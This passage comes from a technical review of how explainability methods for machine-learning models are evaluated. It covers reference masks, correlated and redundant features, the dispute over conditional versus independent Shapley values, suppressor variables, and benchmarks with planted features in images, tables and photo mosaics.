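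*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) measured the correlations between 14 metrics' rankings of nine real methods and three dummies (random noise, an edge detector and a blurred spot at the centre). Metrics with different aims showed no significant correlation, as expected if they measure different properties. More troubling, no pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly across all the networks and datasets tested. However, with only 12 methods to rank, the analysis could easily miss a moderate correlation.

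Metrics that agree closely can still be wrong. In Klein and colleagues' study, the three simplicity metrics almost always agreed, but they rated class activation maps as more complex than scattered, noisy maps. Klein and colleagues consider this ranking backwards. They attribute it to all three metrics treating each pixel separately, so that one compact region of many pixels counts as more complex than a few isolated dots.

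## Theory of redundant and correlated features

Every metric so far relies on the mask being correct. When features share information, several masks can be defensible, and the choice between them can determine which explanation scores best. This happens in different ways with exact copies, partly correlated features and suppressor variables. Suppressor variables are unrelated to the target but improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

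### Exact copies

Suppose a medical table has ten columns, and two of them, *a* and *b*, hold the patient's weight in kilograms and in pounds. Weight determines the label, so the experimenter marks both columns as relevant. The trained model happens to rely only on *a*. A perfectly faithful explanation therefore scores *a* at 1 and the other nine columns at 0.

Two marked and eight unmarked features make 16 pairs. Feature *a* outscores all eight unmarked features and *b* ties with all eight, so AUROC is (8 + 4)/16 = 12/16, or 0.75. If every feature with a nonzero score counts as selected, the selection shares one feature with a mask of two, and IoU is 0.5. An explanation that gives *a* and *b* 0.5 each gets 1 on both metrics, although it credits a column that the model ignores. The results change if the experimenter marks only *a*:

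| Explanation | AUROC, *a* and *b* marked | IoU, *a* and *b* marked | AUROC, only *a* marked | IoU, only *a* marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 (faithful) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| *b* = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

With both copies marked, an explanation that names only the ignored column does exactly as well as the faithful one.

Marking only *a* requires knowing that the model uses *a*, which cannot be learned from the data. With both columns on the same scale, the models f = *a*, f = *b* and f = (*a* + *b*)/2 give the same output for every patient. They differ only on rows where *a* and *b* differ, and no real patient produces such a row. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the point more generally. If the features always satisfy some equation, such as *a* − *b* = 0,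 then adding a multiple of its left side to the model changes the formula but not the output for real data.

How a model is trained also affects which features it relies on. Chen and colleagues note that a lasso, a linear model whose training penalty pushes many weights to zero, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group. An elastic net, which adds a second penalty, spreads its weights over the group. With the same data and the same mask, a faithful explanation of the elastic net can therefore score higher than an equally faithful explanation of the lasso.

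A model can also use copies as backups for each other. If f = max(*a*, *b*) and both features are 1, replacing either with 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Backup components inside neural networks cause the same problem.

### Two ways to fill in absent features

Shapley values treat copies differently depending on how the calculation fills in the features that are not yet present. Let *S* be the set of present features, *x* the input to be explained and *X* a random row of the data. The expected output when only *S* is known, v(S), has two common definitions:

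Independent draws: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional draws: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Independent draws take the values of the absent features from random rows, whatever the values of the present features, while conditional draws take them only from rows that match the present values. Independent draws are also called "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional draws are also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs that contains real data.

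Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the case of a copy. Two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x₁. For an input where both are 1:

| | Nothing known | x₁ known | x₂ known | Both known | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
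| Conditional draws | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under conditional draws, x₂ gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. If we add eight unrelated features and mark both copies as relevant, the scores from independent draws have an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the faithful explanation, while the scores from conditional draws have an AUROC of 1.

Partial correlation has a weaker version of the same effect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with the same model, f = x₁, in which x₂ agrees with x₁ only with probability *p*. x₂ still gets zero under independent draws, but under conditional draws it gets (*p* − 0.5)/2 when its value is 1. If *p* is 0.8 and both features are 1, x₂ gets 0.15 and x₁ gets 0.35. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, x₂ gets −0.15 and x₁ gets 0.65, because x₂ being 0 made the actual output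 less likely. Even a slight correlation can affect AUROC, since a score of 0.01 ranks a feature the model ignores above every feature with a score of zero.

Conditional draws even out the credit among correlated features that the model uses. In a linear model, independent draws give feature *i* its weight times its difference from the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), regardless of correlations. Chen and colleagues take the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that average zero. Independent draws give the three features credits of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is unrelated to both, conditional draws give 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the credits for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

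### The dispute over absent features

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent draws on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's true attributes from the numbers a program receives as input. A patient's weight may be tied to many other attributes, but changing one cell of the input row leaves the other cells alone. An explanation of the program should describe the effect of such a change, so the absent features should keep their usual distribution whatever values the other features take. This argument requires no causal knowledge of the world, only the fact that the program computes its output from its inputs. The original definition of SHAP used conditional draws, and its software used independent draws as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warn against attempts to "improve" the software by making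 it conditional.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar view from the Dummy axiom, which says that a feature that cannot change the model's output should get a score of zero. They trained a lasso to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. Of ten features, it used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Shapley values computed with conditional draws were nonzero for the other seven as well. In a fairness check, such scores could lead an auditor to conclude that a model uses a protected attribute when it does not.

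Conditional draws are also hard to carry out. If no other patient shares any feature value with the patient being explained, fixing a single feature leaves only that patient, and all ten features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients with nearly equal values as matches, but the scores changed with how close the values had to be, and they found no principled way to set that threshold.

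Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead defend conditional draws in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in *S*, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest squared error. They report that KernelSHAP, which uses independent draws, can be very wrong when features are dependent, even for a linear model. However, they measure error as distance from the conditional values, so their experiments show how well a method estimates those values but can't establish that they are the right target.

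Frye and colleagues try to settle the dispute with cases where independent draws fail by a standard that both sides might accept. They mainly object that independent draws combine values from unrelated rows, so the model has to run on unfamiliar inputs, as in a deletion test. For an image of a handwritten digit, this mixes pixels from different digits.

Their test on census data shows how this could conceal discrimination. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the input column for sex. The two versions gave the same answer for 98.5 percent of people. With independent draws, the score for sex fell to zero in the second version. With conditional draws, the two versions had similar scores for sex, because the remaining columns still carried much of the same information.

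A second test, by Frye and colleagues, uses a reference mask. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99 percent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two kinds perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features got the five highest scores. Explanations using independent draws were wrong for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while those using conditional draws were wrong far less often. Independent draws did worse because splicing two normal points together often creates an outlier, which the detector flags.

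This is good evidence that independent draws can hide the reason a point is unusual, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the mask describes how the data were generated. A defender of independent draws could argue that the detector does flag spliced points, so scores that reflect this are faithful to it.

The census result can also be read in two ways. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces the disagreement to indirect influence. For example, a lender's model may never receive an applicant's race but use the postcode, which predicts it. Someone looking for discrimination by proxy wants race to get a score. Conditional draws give it one, but they also give a score to every harmless attribute that correlates with the postcode, so the score alone does not show discrimination. Chen and colleagues also see a use for conditional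 values in detecting bias, but add that a plain correlation analysis can identify proxies too.

Frye and colleagues prove that for a perfect model, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the label given the features in *S*, so conditional values describe how well each feature predicts the label. As a check, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from people's use of ten other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The conditional values of the original forest agreed with these gains.

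That result supports Chen and colleagues' proposal to use independent draws for questions about a model and conditional draws for questions about the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) repeats this advice, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends both versions but notes that independent draws are much simpler to compute. Not everyone accepts this division. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that guarantees a feature zero attribution only if neither the model nor the density of the data depends on it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Sarpong and Commey consider the independent version natural for debugging and the conditional version natural for predictive importance.

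A reference mask that marks every feature associated with the label favours conditional draws, while one that marks the features the model uses favours independent draws. A ranking of the two on a single mask therefore mostly reflects whether the experimenter chose to ask about association with the label or use by the model.

### Suppressor variables

With a suppressor, the model relies on a feature that has no association with the label at all. Let the target *z* be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let *d* be noise that is independent of *z* and symmetric around zero. The model receives two features:

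x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁z + (w₁ + w₂)d. This equals *z* for every value of the noise only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the best model is x₁ − x₂. Although x₂ alone predicts *z* no better than chance, its weight is as large in magnitude as that of x₁. If x₂ recorded only half the noise (x₂ = d/2), its weight would have to be even larger, at −2. Keeping only the features with the highest scores therefore does not remove suppressors.

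*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Let *z* be a disease that is equally common in both sexes, and x₁ a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex from x₁ and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

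Most explanation methods give the suppressor a score. Take a case with z = 1 and d = −1, so that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, independent draws | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, conditional draws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Independent draws give all the credit to x₂, because x₁ is at its average value and x₂ is not. Conditional draws also give x₂ credit, because x₁ = 0 could be 1 − 1 or −1 + 1, and the value of x₂ shows which *z* is correct. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in a more general version of the problem, both kinds of Shapley value, LIME, gradients and counterfactual explanations all credit the suppressor. Experiments with planted suppressors give the same result for most methods. Deletion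 tests also credit x₂, because removing it changes the model's output to z + d and increases the error. The covariance in the last row, a method called Pattern, gives x₂ zero because it measures how each feature varies with the output over the whole dataset.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2026) argues that x₂ should not count as relevant. It requires the "statistical association property", which means that a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is associated with the target. According to the paper, a high score for x₂ would mislead a scientist looking for causes or markers of a disease, a doctor checking whether the highlighted features make medical sense, or a patient who wants to know what to change. The paper also questions whether the model "uses" x₂ in any ordinary sense, since its output is *z* and therefore statistically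 independent of x₂. If the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same.

The counterargument is that the model uses x₂. Entering the wrong sex for a patient can change the diagnosis, and losing the column lowers accuracy. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept this when they distinguish features that influence the model (here both) from features related to the target (here only x₁). An explanation for Chen and colleagues' rejected loan applicants would have to include x₂. Haufe and colleagues themselves grant that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses.

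No explanation method can satisfy both the association property and sensitivity, an axiom that Haufe and colleagues cite. Under sensitivity, a feature must get a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the prediction. Changing x₂ alone changes x₁ − x₂, so x₂ must get a nonzero score under sensitivity but a score of zero under the association property. As with Janzing and colleagues' distinction, the disagreement is about whether "changing x₂" means editing one input value or changing the noise in the world. A mask of both features suits the first meaning, while a mask of x₁ alone suits the question of which features are related to the target.

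The association property also has problems as a rule for making masks. Suppose x₂ contains a tiny share of the signal, x₂ = d + 0.001z. The model uses x₂ almost exactly as before, but the rule now marks it because it is associated with the target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that the correct importance of such a feature is unclear. The rule also fails when features matter only in combination. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product, neither feature alone is associated with the target. A mask built from single-feature associations would therefore be empty, even though the two features together determine the target.

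Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use products of features to argue that checking one feature at a time is not enough, and propose a method that considers combinations without crediting suppressors. Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes that a patient takes after eating breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Breakfast carbohydrates average 60 grams, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15 percent of patients have diabetes. A patient who ate 60 grams and has a glucose reading of 149 has a 99.8 percent probability of diabetes. For a patient who ate 110 grams, the same reading is halfway between the levels expected with and without the disease, so the probability is still 15 percent. Shapley values with conditional draws therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. This happens because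 glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and fixing its value creates an association between them.

cc-Shapley observes the feature under study but sets the other features by intervention, which cuts them off from their own causes. Setting the glucose value artificially gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Glucose still gets credit for being more informative when the size of the breakfast is known. On protein measurements from cells, cc-Shapley removed or weakened several negative scores that conflicted with the proteins' individual associations with the target. The method requires the causal graph of the data, which is seldom known, and it explains the relation between features and target rather than a particular model. For non-linear models, Haufe and colleagues point to two 2025 extensions of Pattern, PatternGAM and PatternLocal,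 which have the association property under stated conditions and did better on non-linear benchmark data.

### Remedies and what they require

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep redundant features from distorting an evaluation. One is to list all the valid masks and take the best match. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, do this in GraphXAI, a software library for testing explanations of graphs. Their measure, graph explanation accuracy (GEA), is the highest IoU between the selected features *T* and any mask *M* in the set of valid masks ζ:

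GEA = max over M in ζ of |T ∩ M| / |T ∪ M|

In the weight example, the valid masks are {*a*} and {*b*}. The faithful explanation now gets 1 and the even split gets 0.5. But an explanation that names only *b* also gets 1, even though the model ignores *b*. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a trained network may rely on only one of several rationales, or on something else, and taking the maximum does not detect this.

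GEA requires a complete list of valid masks, which grows quickly. If a label depends on three pieces of evidence and each appears twice, there are 8 masks with one copy of each, or 27 if using both copies is also valid. A longer list also makes a high score more likely by chance. Choosing one feature out of ten at random gives an expected IoU of 0.1 if there is one valid single-feature mask and 0.2 if there are two. Graphs that contain two copies of a planted motif raise the same issue.

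Another remedy is to score groups of features together. Aas and colleagues propose summing the Shapley values of dependent features, while *groupShapley* (2021) and *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) compute Shapley values for groups. In the weight example, *a* and *b* become a single item, so all three explanations get a perfect score. If the groups are independent of one another, the dispute over absent features also disappears, because matching rows on one group gives no information about the others. Suppressors stop being a problem too, because the scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to *z*, provided they keep their signs.

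When redundant features are scored as a group, the evaluation no longer shows which member of the group the model uses, which matters if one of them is a protected attribute. The evaluator also has to know the groups in advance. That is easy for a weight recorded in both kilograms and pounds, but many real features are moderately correlated with many others, and any cut-off for grouping them is partly arbitrary.

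Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, drop the mask and test whether an explanation stays the same when redundant features are merged. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) has a version for redundancy, ERI-R. It computes the explanation with both features present and deletes the score of one. It then merges the features, explains the merged input and measures the average distance Δ between the two sets of scores:

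ERI-R = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A value of 1 means that merging changed nothing. Because the procedure deletes the second feature's score instead of adding it to the first, an explanation that splits credit evenly looks unstable. If the merged weight feature gets a score of 1 and the distance is the absolute difference, the remedies compare as follows:

| Explanation | IoU, *a* and *b* marked | GEA | IoU of groups | ERI-R, deleting *b* | ERI-R, deleting *a* | IoU, only *a* marked |
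|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 (faithful) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| *b* = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

ERI-R favours the faithful explanation only if the evaluator happens to delete the copy that the model ignores. Adding the two scores before the comparison would remove this dependence, but all three explanations would then get 1. ERI-R also requires knowing which features are redundant, and a method that gives every feature zero for every input would get a perfect score. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a measure of stability to use alongside tests of correctness.

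Only the last column reliably ranks the faithful explanation first, and it requires knowing which copy the model uses. An experimenter can find out by changing one copy while holding the other fixed, but this means showing the model a patient whose two weights are inconsistent. Alternatively, the experimenter can build the model so that it can read only one copy.

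## Experiments with relevant features planted in images, tables and text

Experimenters who generate their own data choose which features determine the label, so they can write the reference mask before they train a model. But they don't control what the model learns, so they need a further argument, usually based on accuracy, to treat the mask as a list of the features the model used. If the unmarked features carry no information about the label, even in combination, a model that uses only those features can do no better than guess, so a model that does much better on new data must use at least one marked feature.

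The argument is sound, but the model may still ignore some marked features or use unmarked ones. A faithful explanation can therefore differ from the mask when there are redundant features or suppressors.

### Linear images with a suppressor

For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels, each a weighted sum of three parts:

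x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here *y* is the label (−1 or 1), *a* is a signal pattern, *d* is a distractor pattern, ρ is a random number unrelated to the label, and η is noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal pattern has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern has one in the upper left and one in the upper right. The two patterns overlap in the upper left, and the upper right pixels are suppressors for the pixels there. The mask contains only the pixels of the signal pattern.

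Wilming and colleagues used 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths. They trained logistic regression and a single-layer neural network on 800 images from each dataset and computed explanations on the other 200. Both classifiers were almost perfect at the highest signal strength. The explanations were scored by AUROC and by precision at 90 percent specificity, which is the precision at the lowest threshold that keeps at least 90 percent of the unmarked pixels below it.

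| Method | AUROC of the average map, strong signal |
|---|---|
| Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | close to 1 |
| Correlation with the model's output | somewhat lower and more variable |
| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance | about 0.6 |
| Any method, no signal in the data | about 0.5 |

The ranking was similar for precision at 90 percent specificity. LRP and permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values across images and records the rise in errors, gave the suppressors in the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left corner, where the signal is free of the distractor.

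Wilming and colleagues added the precision metric so that an explanation would be penalized little for leaving out marked pixels that the model ignores. It works as intended only if those pixels score exactly zero. Suppose 20 of the 64 pixels are marked and the model uses five of them. If the other 59 pixels all score zero, the threshold stops above those scores and precision is 1. If they have small random scores instead, the threshold falls until four unmarked pixels score above it, and precision drops to about 0.6.

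The experiment's design nearly guarantees that Pattern succeeds, because the mask contains the pixels associated with the label and Pattern measures each pixel's covariance with the output of a model that predicts the label almost perfectly. FIRM gives the same result on these data apart from a rescaling of each pixel, and PatternNet applies the idea inside a network. The weights of the logistic regression fully describe the model, but they scored lower than Pattern because the model puts weight on the upper right corner. The experiment is strong evidence that common methods highlight features unrelated to the label, but its ranking is of little use for judging faithfulness. PatternNet and PatternAttribution even produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and that map bore little resemblance to the image.

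### Non-linear problems and correlated backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this design to problems that a linear model cannot solve. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped pieces from the game Tetris on backgrounds of 64 × 64 pixels and set four tasks:

- Linear: the image contains a T in the upper left or an L in the lower right, added to the background.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes multiply the background instead.
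- Moving shapes: a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each either added or subtracted, and the class depends on whether their signs agree.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet, giving 12 datasets of 40,000 images. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so background pixels near a shape become suppressors. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask covers the positions of both the T and the L, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

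Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and kept those that averaged at least 80 percent accuracy on new images. They compared 16 explanation methods with four maps that do not depend on the model: the outputs of two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random numbers and the image itself. They measured relevance mass and a version of earth mover's distance rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

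On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all 16 methods, both for moving shapes and in the XOR task. The study's main comparison covered LIME, LRP, SHAP and integrated gradients, and LIME often failed to produce a sensible map for any of the three models. Scores were usually lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and relevance mass for moving shapes dropped most clearly. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution again did well in the linear task but did badly once the shapes moved. They tended to reproduce the fixed shapes of both classes, which suited the XOR task because both shapes are always present there.

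The Laplace filter had an advantage in these images. The background was smoothed with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the shapes with only 1.5, so the sharpest edges belong to the shapes. The moving shapes also had to be very prominent for the networks to learn the task, and Clark and colleagues caution that objects in real pictures stand out less. The filter's score shows how well a map can match the mask using the image alone. A method that scores lower may be explaining the network badly, or it may be correctly highlighting background that the network uses as a suppressor. Comparison with the mask can't distinguish these cases, because every background pixel is labeled irrelevant.

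The same ambiguity affects a comparison between networks. On moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds, the fully connected network reached 99.5 percent accuracy and the convolutional network 100 percent, but their explanations matched the mask to very different degrees. Two networks can solve a task equally well using different pixels, so part of that difference may come from the pixels each network used.

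*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) combines these datasets with the linear images and a set of brain scans in a prototype website that scores submitted explanation methods and ranks them on a leaderboard. The scans are slices from 1,007 healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions drawn on each slice. A network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones, and the mask marks the lesions. An earlier study with these scans found that explanations matched the lesions better when more of the network had been pre-trained, and when the pre-training had used similar scans.

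### Shapes for testing class activation maps

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark that uses planted shapes to judge other metrics. Its images contain circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use different backgrounds from the training images. Four networks, two of them recent designs, reached about 99 percent accuracy. Because the backgrounds do not predict the class, the networks must have used the shapes to reach this accuracy.

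Domeniconi and colleagues ran five versions of class activation maps and five other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. They took the cosine similarity between each map and the mask as the map's true quality, and measured how closely several metrics that need no mask agreed with it. Average Drop, a popular metric based on how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted parts of an image, agreed least. ARCC, their own combination of a deletion test, a stability test and a reward for small maps, agreed most.

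The trivial baselines are more direct evidence against Average Drop. A map that gives every pixel the highest score leaves the image intact, so the model's confidence does not fall and the map gets a perfect result. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a map with a score of 0.5 almost everywhere did about as well as real explanations on Average Drop and on ADCC, an older combined metric that includes it. ARCC and its deletion test, ROAD, gave all the trivial maps low scores.

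The evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD is weaker. Many of the planted shapes are deliberately very small, which favours ARCC because it rewards small maps. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, the two metrics performed about equally well.

Using cosine similarity also means assuming that a network uses the whole shape, which 99 percent accuracy does not establish. A network could recognise a square by its corners. If it used a quarter of the shape's pixels and a map marked exactly those, the similarity would be √(1/4), or 0.5. A uniform blob covering the shape and three times as much background would get the same score. A mask of the figure's own pixels would also leave out the inside of an empty circle, although checking the inside is an obvious way to tell an empty circle from a filled one.

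### Synthetic tables

Tables make it easy to vary the correlation between features. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) does this with XAI-Bench, a collection of generated datasets in which every pair of normally distributed features has the same correlation ρ. XAI-Bench has no reference mask, but because the distribution is known, experimenters can calculate exactly how much the model's expected output changes when one feature's value is replaced with draws conditional on the other features. Its "faithfulness" metric is the correlation between these changes and the relevance scores.

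With uncorrelated features and a linear rule for the label, most methods scored above 0.9 on a neural network. Scores generally fell as ρ rose. At ρ = 0.99, LIME's score had dropped by as much as 90 percent, while MAPLE, which combines local models with similar training examples, stayed fairly stable on two of the non-linear datasets. The results for a neural network at ρ = 0.5, on data with a non-linear rule, include a baseline of random scores:

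| Method | Faithfulness | Match with conditional Shapley values | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| MAPLE | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| breakDown | 0.11 | −0.13 | 0.56 |
| L2X | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

L2X did no better than random scores on the first two metrics. All methods scored close to chance on monotonicity, which checks whether features added in order of their scores have effects of matching size. SHAPR's lead is unsurprising because this method, from Aas and colleagues, is conditional and the metrics also use conditional draws.

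The same choice explains part of the fall at high correlations. For the model f = x₁ + 2x₂, with both features averaging zero, the Shapley values with independent draws at the point (1, 0.98) are 1 and 1.96. If the features are uncorrelated, removing them changes the output by exactly these amounts. If their correlation is 0.99, each feature nearly determines the other, and the changes shrink to 0.03 and 0.02. This reverses their order, so the metric falls from 1 to −1 even though the model and the scores are the same. Liu and colleagues also provide versions of their metrics with independent draws.

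*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) introduces a benchmark of generated tables with 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which five or six determine which of three classes has the highest score. In the linear task, each class score is a weighted sum. The sparse task uses formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses products such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The proposed method, also called AGOP-IxG, multiplies the gradient *g* of the predicted class's output by a matrix *M*, the average of ggᵀ over the training rows, after discarding the directions in which the gradients vary little. Each feature's score is its entry in the resulting vector times the feature's distance from its average.

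The next table gives the share of total relevance on the noise features, where lower is better, and the share of the top five or six features that are correct. Katakam did not include a random baseline, but the number of features determines its expected values.

| Method | Noise share: linear | Sparse | Interaction | Top features correct: linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
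| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Every method beat chance, but LIME did so only narrowly outside the linear task. AGOP-IxG had the lowest noise share throughout and took at most a tenth of a second per test set, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. The five methods hardly differed in a remove-and-retrain test on two real datasets.

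Test accuracy of 84 to 92 percent shows that the networks used some of the planted features, but not that they ignored the noise features. They may not have, because Katakam reports 100 percent accuracy on the training data even though noise added to the class scores had changed some of the labels. A network can fit changed labels by memorising the rows, and the noise features help to tell rows apart. Relevance on those features may then be faithful, and a method that filters it out would score better by hiding it. Shuffling the noise features in the test rows and checking whether the output changes would show whether the networks use them.

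The reference relevance has a separate problem in the linear task. It multiplies each feature's distance from its average by the feature's weight for the correct class only. If a feature had a weight of 1.5 in all three class scores, it would change them all equally and never affect which was highest. The feature would still count as relevant under the reference, even though a network trained on the labels wouldn't need it to predict them.

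### Mosaics of natural photographs

Planted shapes and generated tables look little like the data that people want explained. Mosaic tests use real photographs and treat each whole picture as a region. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arranged four pictures in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes. They then asked each explanation method why the network saw the target class. Their score, Focus, is the share of positive relevance that falls on the two target tiles, so a random map gets 0.5. The results for one network design, ResNet-18, on four collections were:

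| Method | Dogs and cats | Artworks | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

To check that a high score depends on the network, Arias-Duart and colleagues repeated the test with random weights. Grad-CAM's average Focus score on mosaics of dogs and cats fell from 0.94 to 0.49. Randomising only the last layer also reduced the score to chance.

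Marking whole tiles rather than objects avoids penalising a method for revealing a shortcut. If a network recognises horses by a source tag, the relevance should still fall on the tiles with horses, because that is where the tags are. However, the test assumes that evidence for a class appears only in pictures of that class, which is sometimes false. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM placed part of its relevance for "peacock" on an iguana, on a round scale below the jaw that resembles the eye-shaped spots on a peacock's feathers. Focus was 0.49, against 0.82 in a mosaic where the scale was hardly visible. If the network did respond to the scale, the explanation received a lower score for being correct. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to look for biases in networks, which presupposes that the explanation is right and the assumption about the tiles is wrong.

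Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested the assumption with classes chosen to be easy or hard to tell apart. Scores were much lower for two similar breeds of mountain dog than for cats and sports cars. They also measured how consistently the methods ranked across different mosaics, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect agreement. With a ResNet-50 network, agreement was 0.88 for cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. With a smaller network, agreement stayed below 0.6.

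They also added a count of negative relevance, which should fall on the tiles of other classes. No method did well on every resulting metric. B-cos, a network design with built-in explanations, had high precision but almost no negative relevance, so its specificity was close to zero. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map with a single highlighted pixel can get a perfect score, and that a low score can come from a poor network as well as a poor explanation. They describe a stricter version by Rao and colleagues that computes a separate output from each tile alone, so relevance on any other tile is certainly a mistake.

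### Making a model need the planted feature

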